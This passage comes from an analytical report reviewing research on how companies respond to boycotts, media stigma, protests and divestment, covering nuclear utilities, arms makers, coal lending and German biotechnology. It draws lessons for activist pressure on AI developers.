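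In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) counted the "prosocial claims" made by the targets of 221 boycotts from 1990 to 2005. These claims are public statements about a company's good works, such as donations to charity or environmental projects. Companies made significantly more of them after a boycott began. The increase was larger if the boycott received more coverage, if the company had a better reputation, or if it had made many such claims before.

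However, companies with both a good reputation and a long record of such claims were less likely to respond at all. McDonnell and King call this "buffering" and suggest that these companies feel protected by their past good works. The companies with the best public image may therefore be among the hardest for activists to get a response from.

By making prosocial claims, a company can dilute bad publicity without admitting that its critics have a point. The claims may cost little more than the expense of publicizing them, which makes them the cheap symbolic response that the rule for conceding predicts.

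Companies can also respond with silence, as Lyon and Maxwell predicted. Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis added statistical evidence in *Strategic Silence* (2018), finding that some companies kept quiet about earning a place in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index to avoid charges of hypocrisy. The two responses are compatible, since a company attacked for pollution can advertise its donations to schools while saying nothing about an environmental award.

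### When a symbolic response has real effects

A gesture meant to protect a company's image can also make it easier for later critics to influence the company. McDonnell and colleagues studied two common measures of this kind, a board committee on social responsibility and an annual report on the subject. Between 1993 and 2009, the share of companies in their sample with a committee rose from about 13% to 28%, and the share that published a report rose from almost none to about 26%, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015).

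Companies that had faced more boycotts and shareholder proposals were more likely to adopt these measures. The researchers then asked whether adopting them changed how a company treated its critics, as measured by its response to shareholder proposals on social issues. A company could agree to a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, for permission to exclude it. A company that agreed to every proposal scored 1, and one that tried to exclude them all scored −1.

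The researchers compared 121 cases in which a company created a committee or report with 121 similar companies that did not. The companies that did became more receptive than the comparison group, and the difference was still present up to four years later. Part of the difference arose because the comparison companies became less receptive, so the committees and reports may have preserved receptiveness as well as increased it.

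Nike, the researchers' main example, for years denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. After protests at more than 40 universities in the late 1990s, it adopted a code of conduct and audited its factories more than 600 times in five years. In 2001 it created a board committee and began publishing reports. Over two decades it agreed to all but two of the social proposals it received from shareholders.

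McDonnell and colleagues also checked whether the adopters' social responsibility ratings improved relative to those of other companies, to rule out the possibility that the adopters were simply becoming more responsible in general. They found no significant difference. This supports their explanation, but it also means that the adopters became more receptive without a measurable improvement in their overall record.

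The study also shows that actual shareholder votes differ greatly from the binding votes in Broccardo and colleagues' model. Only four of 1,181 proposals at large US companies between 2006 and 2014 won a majority, and almost all such votes are advisory. A losing vote can still have an effect. In 2011, McDonald's shareholders rejected a proposal to replace the company's foam cups, but it received enough votes to get the company's attention. McDonald's began using paper cups in its US restaurants within two years. It had a ready substitute and did not have to stop selling any drinks.

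### What these samples leave out

King's sample includes only boycotts reported in at least one national newspaper. Most boycotts probably never get that coverage, so the share of all boycotts that win a concession is likely to be lower than his figures suggest. The sample also leaves out companies that give in before anyone calls a boycott, a situation Baron compares to the presidential veto.

Activists also do not choose targets at random. King found that boycotts were more likely to hit companies that *Fortune* ranked highly, that had been boycotted before, or that were in often-boycotted industries. The protesters of 1962 to 1990 tended to choose large companies with weak finances. A tactic that works against a vulnerable or famous company may fail against one that activists have not targeted. King's share-price and coverage results changed little when he adjusted for a company's chance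 of being a target, but this adjustment relies on assumptions about how activists choose.

King counted articles only until the company conceded, so a company that gave in after two days would appear to have faced little coverage. This would make the link between coverage and concessions look weaker than it is. On the other hand, reporters may cover a campaign because people expect it to succeed, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

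The media have also changed since these studies. King's data end in 2005, before social media made it easy for anyone to call a boycott. In 2011 he advised companies with a good reputation to concede early, before the coverage overwhelmed them. By 2017 he thought boycotts had become so common that companies might do better to "wait it out". A shorter public attention span favours the company in the contest of endurance that Egorov and Harstad describe.

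These studies also follow one company at a time, so they do not measure whether the contested activity moves to rivals. King's 2011 data end six months after the announcement, so they miss most reversals. Studies that use share prices can cover only publicly traded companies, which excludes start-ups and other private firms.

The boycotts King studied differ most from pressure on AI companies in what the boycotters demanded. Religious complaints accounted for 23% of his boycotts, racial discrimination for 13%, environmental concerns for 11%, labour issues for 10% and problems with consumer products for 9%. The demands he describes concern advertisements, hiring, political donations and similar conduct, and none of his examples involves a company abandoning a line of research. Toyota could replace its advertisement and Disney could promote eight executives without giving up a product, so their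 concessions provide little evidence of how a company would respond if it had to give up the technology its business depends on.

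## Studies of firms leaving stigmatised industries

Studies of nuclear power and the arms industry examine companies giving up part of a stigmatised business, a bigger concession than most boycott organisers ask for. They suggest that disapproval pushes companies out, especially those with little at stake. Whether the activity itself shrinks depends largely on whether the company closes the asset or sells it.

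### Which reactors utilities abandoned

US utilities never finished about half of the nuclear reactors they ordered. From 1980 to 1989, they cancelled 39 reactors and completed 67. *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement* (Piazza and Perretti, 2015) tries to explain why they completed some and abandoned others. The usual explanations, such as slower growth in demand, stricter regulation and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, cannot alone explain the difference because they applied to every unfinished reactor at once.

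According to Piazza's dissertation, the study began with 253 approved reactors and left out those completed before 1970 and those that a state government or a court had stopped. Utilities themselves chose to complete or cancel the remaining 214 between 1970 and 2000.

To measure stigma, Piazza classified about 5,700 *New York Times* articles on civilian nuclear power as positive, negative or neutral. Stigma intensity was the share of articles over the previous three years that were negative, and media exposure was the total number of articles in the same period. A utility's involvement was the share of its generating units that were nuclear, which averaged only 13%.

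Piazza and Perretti then used logistic regression to estimate how the negative share of coverage and involvement each changed the probability of cancellation, holding constant about 20 other factors, including the reactor's size and type, fuel prices and the Three Mile Island accident. An increase of one standard deviation in the negative share of coverage raised the probability by about 13 percentage points, while the same increase in involvement lowered it by about the same amount. The dissertation's text describes these as changes in the odds and sometimes reverses their direction, but its tables and charts support this reading.

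The effect of negative coverage fell from about 20 points when coverage was light to about 5 when it was heavy. Snoeren notes in *When Too Much Is Too Much* that the effect could even become negative. Piazza and Perretti's explanation is that people get used to repeated criticism, so a company that survives the first wave faces less scrutiny later.

The study's explanation for the effect of involvement is that managers are reluctant to drop an activity they see as central to the company's identity. Another explanation, suggested by the rule for conceding, is that a utility with many coal and gas plants had a ready substitute for a new reactor. The study cannot separate these explanations, but either would also make it harder for an AI developer that depends on one business to give it up.

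The measure of stigma also captures bad economic news. Piazza's examples of negative articles include one in which experts expected reactor construction to end because of rising costs and slower growth in demand. When reactors became a worse investment, newspapers probably printed more articles like this, and utilities would have cancelled more reactors even if nobody had disapproved of them. In addition, every reactor had the same stigma score in a given year, so the 214 reactors provide fewer than 214 independent tests.

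Piazza and Perretti tried to rule out cost as an explanation. They estimated construction costs for 84 reactors and found that the cancelled ones would have cost about 8% more than the completed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But utilities had cancelled only 10 of the 84, so the test could have missed a real effect.

It is also unclear how much of the pressure was reputational. Utilities were local monopolies, so customers could not leave in protest, but opponents could delay a reactor through the licensing system. Piazza and Perretti (2019) write in *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* that the system's many public hearings gave opponents openings for "endless obstruction". Excluding reactors that courts or states stopped does not account for the cost of these delays.

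### Why more coverage can help one campaign and weaken another

These results seem to contradict King's finding that boycotts did better with more coverage, whatever its tone. In the nuclear study, tone mattered, but it mattered less when there was a lot of coverage.

One difference is that the boycotts King studied received a handful of articles at most, while the *New York Times* published an average of about 140 a year on nuclear power between 1960 and 2000. A few extra articles can make people aware of an obscure boycott, but readers who have already seen hundreds about reactors are unlikely to learn much from another.

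The two studies also measured coverage of different things. Articles about a boycott name a company, and that company can hope to end the coverage by conceding. Most articles about nuclear power were about the industry or someone else's reactor. A utility could not stop this coverage by cancelling its own reactor, so under the rule for conceding, the coverage gave it little reason to cancel.

Tone may also have varied less in the articles King studied, since almost any report of a boycott repeats the accusation. Coverage of nuclear power included favourable articles about new technology and surveys of scientists, so its balance could change from year to year. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them. If they are right, campaigners benefit from more coverage while their target is little known, and later depend more on its tone.

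### What kind of protest came before a cancellation

In the second chapter of his dissertation, written with Dan Wang, Piazza matched 241 proposed reactors with 341 anti-nuclear protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1995. Utilities were far more likely to cancel a reactor if there had been a protest within 100 miles of it before the project ended. Nearby nuclear accidents made no difference to whether utilities cancelled.

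| Event within 100 miles | Completed | Cancelled | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one protest | 30 | 82 | 73% |
| No protest | 99 | 30 | 23% |
| At least one accident | 28 | 23 | 45% |
| No accident | 101 | 89 | 47% |

Protests were rare before 1975, so reactors completed earlier were unlikely to face one, and delayed projects had more time to face one. The difference of 50 percentage points therefore does not measure the effect of protest. In the first chapter, which controlled for the tone of coverage and other factors, reactors in states with more protests were no more likely to be cancelled.

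Piazza and Wang then compared the protests with each other by pairing each one with every unfinished reactor within 100 miles, which produced 1,169 pairs, and estimating how quickly cancellation followed. Cancellation was slower after protests that also raised unrelated issues. The cancellation rate was 33% to 44% lower after a protest with one other demand than after a purely anti-nuclear protest, depending on which other factors the calculation included.

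Activists at the time disagreed about whether to concentrate on stopping reactors or to connect the cause to workers' rights, gay rights or the end of capitalism. Industry representatives used the broader demands to question the movement's real purpose.

Variety in tactics had the opposite effect. The rate of cancellations was about 15% higher after protests that used two tactics than after protests that used one, and the benefit was greatest for protests with few other demands. However, disruptive tactics were associated with fewer cancellations after controlling for the number of tactics. A protest was also less likely to succeed if other protests nearby raised many different issues, perhaps because they competed for public attention.

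Protests farther from a reactor were followed by slightly more cancellations than closer protests were. This casts doubt on whether the protests caused the cancellations, because local opposition should matter most to a local project. Many protests took place in cities, where the national mood may have been more visible than opposition to any particular plant.

### When a concession brings more protest

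A company may concede to a campaign in the hope of ending it. Piazza and Perretti tested whether this works by counting protests in 2,025 US counties within 100 miles of a proposed nuclear reactor. Each additional cancellation nearby was associated with 27% more anti-nuclear protest in a county, and each completed reactor with 14% less. Completed reactors were also associated with 2.3% more protest about other issues, which suggests that some defeated activists moved to new causes.

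One such sequence began in 1974, when Sam Lovejoy, a local farmer, sabotaged a weather tower in Montague, Massachusetts, to oppose a planned nuclear plant, then turned himself in. The utility postponed the plant indefinitely in 1975. Lovejoy and other activists later helped found the Clamshell Alliance. About 2,000 people joined the alliance's 1977 protest at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and police arrested more than 1,400 of them. Activists later began opposing two nearby plants that had been running without controversy.

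The percentages describe small numbers, since most counties had no anti-nuclear protests in most years. Protests and cancellations both increased nationally in the late 1970s, which could create a misleading correlation between them. Piazza and Perretti controlled for national trends, and a simpler comparison of counties within the same year gave similar results.

This finding complicates the rule for conceding, which is based only on the damage that a concession would prevent. If giving up one reactor encourages protesters to oppose the next, the company may do better to resist. Activists can try to solve this problem by credibly promising to end their campaign if the company concedes, which is the reward in Baron and Diermeier's account of a campaign.

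Pacific Gas & Electric obtained such a promise in California. After local opponents made it abandon a plant at Bodega Bay in 1964, it negotiated with the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, over where to build next. The company agreed not to build at Nipomo Dunes, and in return the club supported a plant at Diablo Canyon. Other activists fought that plant for about 20 years, but its two reactors began supplying power in 1985 and 1986.

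### Arms makers that sold their weapons businesses

Arms manufacturers face a more permanent stigma than electric utilities, because critics object to the product itself. *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries* (Durand and Vergne, 2015) found that these companies were more likely to sell arms assets after media attacks. Attacks on the company had the largest effect, followed by attacks on other companies making similar weapons, and then attacks on makers of other kinds of weapons.

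Criticism of one company can therefore influence companies that critics haven't named, although less strongly. This fits the contrast between the nuclear and boycott studies, since a company has more reason to think its own decision will matter when it is criticised directly.

Durand and Vergne argue that companies in stigmatised industries avoid publicising their membership. A weapons maker that defends itself in public reminds people that it makes weapons, so selling a division may be more discreet. The companies in McDonnell and King's study instead answered boycotts with public statements about their good works. A company with an otherwise ordinary business can draw attention away from a controversy more easily than one whose whole industry is stigmatised.

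The study shows that companies reduced their own involvement, but not that global weapons production fell. If another manufacturer buys a factory and keeps it running, all of the factory's production moves to the new owner.

### How shareholders help companies resist

When one company gives in to criticism, its competitors may face pressure to do the same. In 2000 the gun maker Smith & Wesson agreed to stricter safety measures for the sale and use of its handguns. President Bill Clinton hoped other manufacturers would follow, while rivals feared the agreement would lead to more regulation of the whole industry.

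An investor who owns stock in several arms manufacturers has the same fear. *How Common Owners Contain the Costs of Media Disapproval in Controversial Industries* (DesJardine, Sadri Karami and Samei, 2025) tests whether such "common owners" buy into criticised companies to keep them from giving in. It covers 151 listed arms manufacturers between 2000 and 2016 and uses 2,827 articles criticising their military business.

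After a company received more criticism, large shareholders of its competitors increased their stakes in it. DesJardine and colleagues estimate the increase at 0.026% of the company's shares per critical article. For a company of average value, that is about $2.55 million from each competitor's investors. These figures slightly overstate the effect, because the calculation uses the logarithm of the number of articles. The effect was clear only for criticism from politicians, not for criticism from activists, journalists and other non-political sources.

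They then measured how far companies moved away from the arms business by adding up sales of military divisions and purchases of civilian ones, and subtracting deals in the other direction. Companies moved away less over the next two years if common owners had increased their stakes. This offers one explanation for why criticism sometimes fails even when giving in would benefit the company, since its shareholders may care more about the other companies they own.

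The evidence about motives is weaker. Nearly all the buying came from index-style investors, which hold broad collections of shares and have limited freedom to choose among them, so they may have bought for reasons unrelated to the criticism. The study tracked changes in ownership, not whether shareholders privately told managers to resist. The estimated effect of criticism on resistance through changes in ownership is only just statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.046).

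### Where the assets went

"Divestment" can mean that a company sells a factory or that an investor sells shares in the company. The effect of selling a factory depends on how the new owner runs it. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, followed US industrial plants after companies under environmental pressure sold them. According to Gies College of Business (2025), they tracked the plants' emissions with data from the Environmental Protection Agency.

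Pollution did not fall after firms sold their polluting plants. The buyers faced less environmental pressure than the sellers. They often had supply contracts or joint ventures with the sellers, who could therefore keep doing business with plants they no longer owned. After the sales, the sellers talked more about their sustainable policies in calls with investors. They also received better environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, paid less to comply with regulations and earned higher returns when they sold dirtier plants.

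In the displacement formula, this is a case where others replace 100% of the withdrawn activity. The pressure changed who owned the pollution and rewarded the seller for a symbolic response. It may also have made the next campaign harder, because the new owners have less to fear from critics.

Duchin and colleagues found most of these effects only when companies sold polluting plants, not clean ones, which suggests that companies weren't simply selling plants for ordinary business reasons and seeing their ratings improve anyway. A more important limitation is that a study of sales leaves out plants that companies closed under pressure. The results are also averages, so some buyers may have cleaned up their plants while others let them get worse.

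Unlike these plants, cancelled reactors had no new owner to take over and run them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2000, so the US industry did stop expanding, although stigma was only one cause. Existing plants were much harder to stop. The activist and writer Bill Moyer counted 42 new plants that started up between 1978 and 1990, which raised the number in operation from 71 to 113.

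The US retreat from nuclear power did not spread to France, Japan or Russia, where the state financed and oversaw the industry. In 2017 France still got 72% of its electricity from nuclear plants. US utilities that cancelled reactors had to meet demand some other way, and their main alternatives were coal, oil and gas. The campaign slowed the growth of nuclear power, but it may have increased the harm from fossil fuels.

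### What happens when investors sell their shares

When an investor sells shares, somebody else buys them and the company keeps operating. The sale can affect the company's plans only indirectly. For example, it can lower the share price, which raises the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract money for new projects.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), calculated how large this effect should be. When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, others must hold more of them than they otherwise would, and they demand a higher return for the extra risk. In a simple version of their model:

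*rise in the cost of capital = k × s ÷ (1 − s)*

Here *s* is the fraction of all invested wealth held by investors who divest. *k* is larger when the targeted companies are a big part of the market, and smaller when their shares move closely with those of other companies. Shares of dirty and clean companies tend to move together, so other investors can replace one with the other at little extra risk.

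Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that existing divestment raised the cost of capital by about 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or about $44,000 a year for a company raising $1 billion. To raise it by one percentage point, divesting investors would need to hold more than 80% of all invested wealth. The effect grows faster than participation, as in Broccardo and colleagues' model of boycotts. If divesting investors' share of wealth quadrupled from 20% to 80%, the effect on the cost of capital would be 16 times as large.

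The main objection is that the model assumes other investors are willing to buy whatever the divesting investors sell. If many funds' rules prevent them from buying, the share price has to fall further. The model also leaves out any effect of divestment on politics or public opinion.

Investors may also avoid stigmatised shares less than it appears. Columbia Business School's *Does Divesting Sin Stocks Really Hurt Targeted Companies* describes a study of "sin stocks", such as shares in alcohol and gun companies. Between 2010 and 2019, institutions held a smaller share of these companies than of others. The gap was 7.9%, up from 4.3% in the previous decade. The label had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for characteristics such as size, profitability and risk. However, stigma may itself affect some of those characteristics, in which case controlling for them hides part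 of its effect.

Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue make a different criticism in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*. They found that when capital became more expensive, the most polluting companies became dirtier, possibly because a company short of money keeps its old equipment running instead of investing in cleaner methods. Cheaper capital hardly changed the least polluting companies, which had few emissions left to cut. The average dirty company emitted 261 times as much greenhouse gas per dollar of revenue as the average clean one.

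However, if expensive capital makes a company shrink, its total emissions can fall even as its emissions per dollar rise. Most of the changes in financing costs that Hartzmark and Shue studied had causes other than divestment. Their criticism is also hard to combine with Berk and van Binsbergen's, because if divestment hardly changes the cost of capital, it cannot do much harm by raising it.

### Loans and public signals

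Banks can have more influence than shareholders because they provide new money. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Daniel Green and Boris Vallée studied banks that restricted lending to the coal industry. Coal companies whose lenders adopted strong restrictions reduced their borrowing by about a quarter compared with those whose lenders did not. They were also more likely to close coal facilities, which reduced emissions.

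These companies apparently could not replace all the lost loans. A coal company often depends on a few banks that know its business, while thousands of investors can buy its shares. But cheaper gas and renewable energy were already replacing coal in many countries, so some banks may have stopped lending to companies that were going to shrink anyway. A lending ban might not have the same effect on a growing industry that other financiers were eager to support.

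Divestment can also work as a public signal, even if the sale itself does not affect the company's finances. *The Analogical Construction of Stigma as a Moral Dualism* describes how climate activists used the fossil fuel divestment movement to stigmatise the industry. Marco Becht, Anete Pajuste and Anna Toniolo found in *Voice Through Divestment* that the share prices of companies with high carbon emissions fell when divestment pledges attracted attention on social media.

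In their account, an investor who divests publicly is also using voice, so exit and voice are less distinct than in Broccardo and colleagues' model. A pledge may persuade other investors that stricter regulation or weaker demand is coming, but only if people notice it. A university that announces its reasons may therefore have more effect than a much larger fund that sells quietly.

A fall in the share price does not show that a company will produce less coal or oil. Investors may be wrong about future regulation, and companies can keep producing at a lower valuation. To show that the pledges had that effect, researchers would need to connect them to cancelled projects or lower production, as Green and Vallée did for bank lending.

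## Case histories of contested research in biotechnology, medicine and climate science

The studies of reactors and arms makers compare companies from the outside, so they provide only indirect evidence of how managers reached their decisions. For *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) interviewed people who had taken part in such decisions at German drug companies in the 1980s. They concluded that protest changed how much and where these companies invested in genetic engineering, although it persuaded almost none of their managers that the technology was wrong.

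### The campaign against genetic engineering in Germany

Genetic engineering lets drug companies produce human proteins, such as insulin, in modified bacteria or cells. In the early 1980s German companies and researchers applied for more biotechnology patents per head than Americans did. Germany had no biotechnology start-ups until the mid-1990s, so turning this research into medicines depended on the established drug companies.

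Weber and colleagues studied six German pharmaceutical companies, which made up about 80% of the research-intensive part of the industry: Bayer, BASF, Hoechst, Schering, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim. They collected 295 newspaper articles, nine hours of television footage, company reports and activists' newsletters, and interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists, most of them for more than two hours. The study covers 1980 to 1990 and stops before a federal law on genetic engineering took effect.

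The Green Party entered the national parliament in 1983 and took up the issue at about the same time. Activists argued that modified bacteria might escape from a factory and could not be recovered. They compared the danger to nuclear contamination, and the comparison became more powerful after Chernobyl in 1986. Women's groups linked genetic screening to Nazi eugenics. The drug industry had little credibility, partly because the manufacturer Grünenthal had refused to withdraw thalidomide, which caused birth defects, until the authorities forced it to.

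One activist told the researchers that companies were convenient targets because a factory is easier to protest at than a university laboratory. As a result, the protests were often about insulin tanks, although some activists cared more about other ethical questions. The activist admitted that companies "sometimes got a harsher treatment than they deserved".

The campaign had little success with the people who usually put reputational pressure on a company. Doctors choose most medicines, so a consumer boycott was impractical, and German patients showed no objection to genetically engineered drugs from abroad. The companies' main shareholders rejected the activists' resolutions. Labour representatives saw the activists as a threat to jobs, and the companies' public relations departments organised a counter-campaign.

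### How protest changed investment decisions

Inside the companies, people who wanted to invest in genetic engineering felt the pressure first. An executive who championed it risked looking distracted by a public fight. One recalled that opposition had delayed a product by several years, which hurt the drug division's standing against the company's other divisions.

Scientists also worried about their standing. A former head of research said that his company sent German staff to a laboratory in the United States, but they did not want to continue the work when they came home. Some did not tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticise it. Most of these scientists had not accepted the activists' arguments, but they disliked being seen as people who did immoral research.

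The protests also deepened existing divisions in management. Genetic engineering favoured molecular biologists over the organic chemists who had built the German drug industry, and some chemists saw it as a threat to their careers. Managers of chemical divisions competed with the drug divisions for money. Both groups could cite public hostility as a reason for caution without agreeing with the activists. Major investments needed the executive board's support, and several interviewees said it was hard to persuade board members to buy American biotechnology companies.

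Finally, the protests made projects look riskier by threatening to delay them. One executive gave the researchers a rule of thumb for how setbacks affect the total return on a drug:

| Setback | Fall in total return |
|---|---|
| Development costs 50% over budget | 10% |
| Production costs 50% over budget | 15% |
| Launch one year late | 30% |

A late launch is expensive because it uses up years of patent protection and lets competitors enter the market first. The figures are one person's estimate, but they explain why managers who cared little about public opinion still cared about protests that could delay a permit.

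Suppose a genetically engineered drug would return $100 million and a new chemical product $80 million (both figures are invented). A one-year delay caused by protests would cut the drug's return to $70 million. A company that can invest in either should switch to the chemical once it thinks the chance of a delay is more than two thirds. A company that makes only drugs would compare the project with other genetically engineered drugs, which face similar delays, so the protests might not change its choice.

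The campaign lowered the expected profit from the contested projects themselves, so companies had less to lose by dropping them. This differs from the rule for conceding, in which a company gives in to avoid damage to the rest of its business. The managers did not see themselves as giving in. Klaus Weber said in Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011) that the process "was not about caving in or winning". Companies denounced the campaign in public while moving their investments, which is the opposite of a symbolic response.

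### Why some companies persisted

The companies differed in how much protest they faced and in who sat on their boards. The table gives the share of executive board members from 1985 to 1989 with a medical, pharmaceutical or biochemical background. The last column is based on experts' ratings and the number of biotechnology products each company launched by 2000.

| Company | Board members with a medical or related background | Local protest | Commercial success in biotechnology |
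|---|---|---|---|
| BASF | 8% | Moderate | Lower |
| Bayer | 9% | Strong | Lower |
| Hoechst | 17% | Strong | Lower |
| Schering | 32% | Strong | Higher |
| Boehringer Mannheim | 49% | Weak | Higher |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | 65% | Weak | Higher |

Hoechst, a chemical and drug company based in Frankfurt, was one of the first to invest in biotechnology. Wolfgang Hilger became its chief executive in 1985 and soon made a very large acquisition in ceramics. In 1988 the board decided to make future biotechnology investments outside Germany to avoid delays and bad publicity. A former executive said colleagues often asked why they should spend money on biotechnology that might pay off in ten years when a chemical product would pay off in two or three.

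Bayer, another early investor with a large chemical business, also failed to follow its first biotechnology product with a steady stream of others. It delayed a plant in Wuppertal that was to make a genetically engineered protein for people with haemophilia, and in 1988 it set up production in Berkeley, California.

Boehringer Mannheim was a privately owned company specializing in drugs. Its chief executive and family owner, Curt Engelhorn, had studied pharmacology in the United States and believed biotechnology would inevitably transform the industry. Authorities in conservative Bavaria approved the expansion of the company's Penzberg plant within a few months, whereas Hoechst waited at least four years for approval in Frankfurt.

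This contrast agrees with the formal models and the study of cancelled reactors, in which diversified companies also gave up contested work more easily. But Boehringer Mannheim also faced less protest than Hoechst, dealt with a friendlier state government and had an owner who was committed to the technology. Any of these could explain much of the difference.

Schering is a better test because it changed its strategy while staying in Berlin, where activists were strong and control of the city government often changed hands. The company also owned chemical businesses, and in the late 1980s it largely avoided commercial biotechnology. New managers took over in 1989 and decided that Schering was primarily a drug company. They began selling its chemical businesses and bought two American biotechnology companies in 1990.

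Schering still avoided building a biotechnology plant in Berlin. In 1995 it hired Boehringer Ingelheim to make the drug betaseron at an existing plant in Baden-Württemberg, a state with a stable conservative government. Schering's history suggests that a company's view of its own business affects how it responds to protest. However, by the early 1990s activists had turned from medicines to genetically modified food, so Schering made its largest commitments as the pressure on drug companies was easing.

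### Where the research went

Much of the research continued in other countries. Hoechst invested in France and Belgium through Roussel-Uclaf, a French drug company it controlled, and BASF built a research centre in Worcester, Massachusetts. In *New Biotech Lab To Give BASF U.S. Presence*, Bain describes an "exodus" of West German biotechnology companies that also included Henkel, which chose Santa Rosa, California. Dolata (1994) gives a similar picture in *Internationales Innovationsmanagement*. He describes Boehringer Mannheim as concentrating on Germany, Boehringer Ingelheim as working in Germany and Austria, and Schering as catching up through acquisitions in the United States.

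Peter Moesta, who directed the BASF venture, said that "the nasty situation" in public opinion had pushed it out of Germany, according to Leff's report in the trade publication BioWorld. BASF considered Strasbourg, the Netherlands and Japan before choosing the eastern United States. It then scored the possible regions on six criteria, with regulation first and the quality of local science second. The biotechnology park in Worcester already had the permits it needed.

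Moving abroad caused problems the companies had not expected. Bayer spread research, development, production and marketing across several American units. Each was responsible for its own profits, had little experience working with the others and often lacked some of the skills needed to bring a drug to market. The work was also far from the executives in Germany who controlled the money. By 1992, when German law permitted most genetic engineering, Bayer's chief executive called it "illusory" to expect the research to return.

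Weber and colleagues looked for evidence of this isolation in patents filed between 1980 and 2000. The main German drug units of Bayer, Hoechst and Schering cited patents from the rest of their own companies significantly less often than the units of six large American companies did. At Bayer and Hoechst, the other units cited their sister units more often than the American units did, so the problem seems to have been getting knowledge back to the main German unit. The researchers call this analysis tentative, and a citation is only a rough sign that one group of scientists has learned from another.

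The history of BASF's laboratory in Worcester complicates the claim that moving harmed the research. In 1995 its scientists created a fully human antibody against a protein involved in arthritis, according to the Taipei Times (2003). In December 2000 the American company Abbott agreed to buy BASF's drug business, including the antibody, for $6.9 billion. Abbott launched the antibody as Humira in 2003, and by 2012 it was the world's best-selling drug, as Xconomy's *Abbott’s Humira, the 3rd-in-Class Drug That Toppled Lipitor as No. 1* (2012) reports.

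Weber and colleagues counted products only up to 2000, so BASF appears in their study as a failure. BASF did not bring the drug to market itself, but the laboratory it built abroad was very productive. The evidence that relocation harmed the work is therefore stronger for Bayer and Hoechst than for BASF, and stronger for selling drugs than for discovering them.

The activists succeeded for several years if their aim was to keep genetic engineering out of their own towns, but they achieved much less if they wanted companies to abandon it. Nobody has measured what share of the lost German research reappeared abroad, a figure needed for the displacement formula.

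### How much of this was caused by reputation?

Weber and colleagues tested several other explanations for the companies' different results. Early entry does not explain them, because only two of the four early entrants succeeded. A lack of knowledge does not explain them either. Bayer and Hoechst held more biotechnology patents than comparable companies, and BASF formed more research alliances, yet all three launched few products.

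The law is a more serious rival explanation. The researchers ended their study period in 1990 to separate the effect of protest from that of regulation, but activists were using existing law before then. In 1985 the Greens joined the government of Hesse, the state that includes Frankfurt. Their environment minister, Joschka Fischer, blocked Hoechst's permits, which a later government restored.

Hoechst received a permit for the second stage of its insulin plant in October 1987. The authorities then ordered a delay after several hundred citizens formally objected, Williams reports in *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany*. In November 1989 a court in Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop construction. It ruled that companies could not build or operate such plants until parliament specifically allowed gene technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. BRIEFING : W. German Gene Plant Blocked*.

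Officials and judges therefore largely caused the delays that made Hoechst's projects look risky. Public hostility encouraged people to file objections and politicians to act on them, but it might have had much less effect without these legal means of delay. The loss of standing among scientists and executives is the part of the mechanism that best fits the definition of reputational pressure, but the evidence for it also depends most heavily on interviews.

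Companies also had scientific and commercial reasons to go abroad. Hoechst paid for a molecular biology department at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. According to the hospital's summary of the agreement, the department would do basic research and was not intended to develop products. BASF had factories in the United States, its second-largest market, but did no research there, and Moesta saw a laboratory as a useful addition. These motives help explain why companies chose America, but not why Hoechst left a nearly finished plant in Frankfurt idle.

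Diversified companies might have neglected biotechnology even without any protest. In the early 1980s, before the campaign peaked, most of BASF's executives saw no need for major investments. To separate the effects of protest and diversification, researchers would need to compare diversified German companies with diversified companies in a country that had little protest. Weber and colleagues made this comparison for patent citations but not for investment decisions.

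Even with Merck added, another diversified German company that launched few products, the sample has only seven companies. Three succeeded, and they were the only three that specialised in drugs or came to do so. If success were random, the chance of this match would be 1 in 35, or about 3%. That figure understates the role of chance, because the researchers developed their explanation while studying the same companies. The interviewees were also recalling events from years earlier, and executives may prefer to blame activists for a poor investment record.

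The study is therefore more convincing about how protest can affect a company than about how much it does. In a review for Jotwell, Sharon Gilad valued it for explaining why companies respond differently to similar pressure, differences that most earlier research had averaged over.

Hoechst's insulin plant could have opened in 1988 but still lacked a commercial licence years later, according to India Environment Portal's *Technological juggernaut loses speed*. The Genetic Literacy Project, which promotes biotechnology, says final approval came in 1998. Hoechst later merged its drug business into Aventis, now part of the French company Sanofi.

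In October 2026 Sanofi began building a new insulin factory in Frankfurt, where it already has one. The investment is about €2 billion, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Sanofi baut neue Insulinfabrik in Frankfurt für Milliarden Euro* (2026). Pinching (2026), in *Sanofi breaks ground on new insulin facility*, reports that the premier of Hesse attended the groundbreaking ceremony and that Sanofi plans to reach full production in 2032.

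### The abortion pill mifepristone

Roussel-Uclaf, the French company through which Hoechst moved some of its biotechnology abroad, faced a different campaign the same year. It had developed mifepristone, then known as RU-486, which blocks the hormone progesterone and is taken with a second drug to end an early pregnancy. France approved mifepristone in September 1988, and anti-abortion groups threatened to boycott the products of both Roussel-Uclaf and Hoechst.

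Some opponents of mifepristone compared the pill to the poison gas used in Nazi death camps. Hoechst was especially vulnerable to this comparison because it was a successor to IG Farben, the chemical group that part-owned the gas's supplier. Hilger, Hoechst's chief executive, also personally opposed abortion. Hoechst and Roussel-Uclaf had little to gain by defending the drug, because it could earn only a tiny part of what they made from other medicines and chemicals. In late October 1988 Roussel-Uclaf announced that it would stop distributing the drug.

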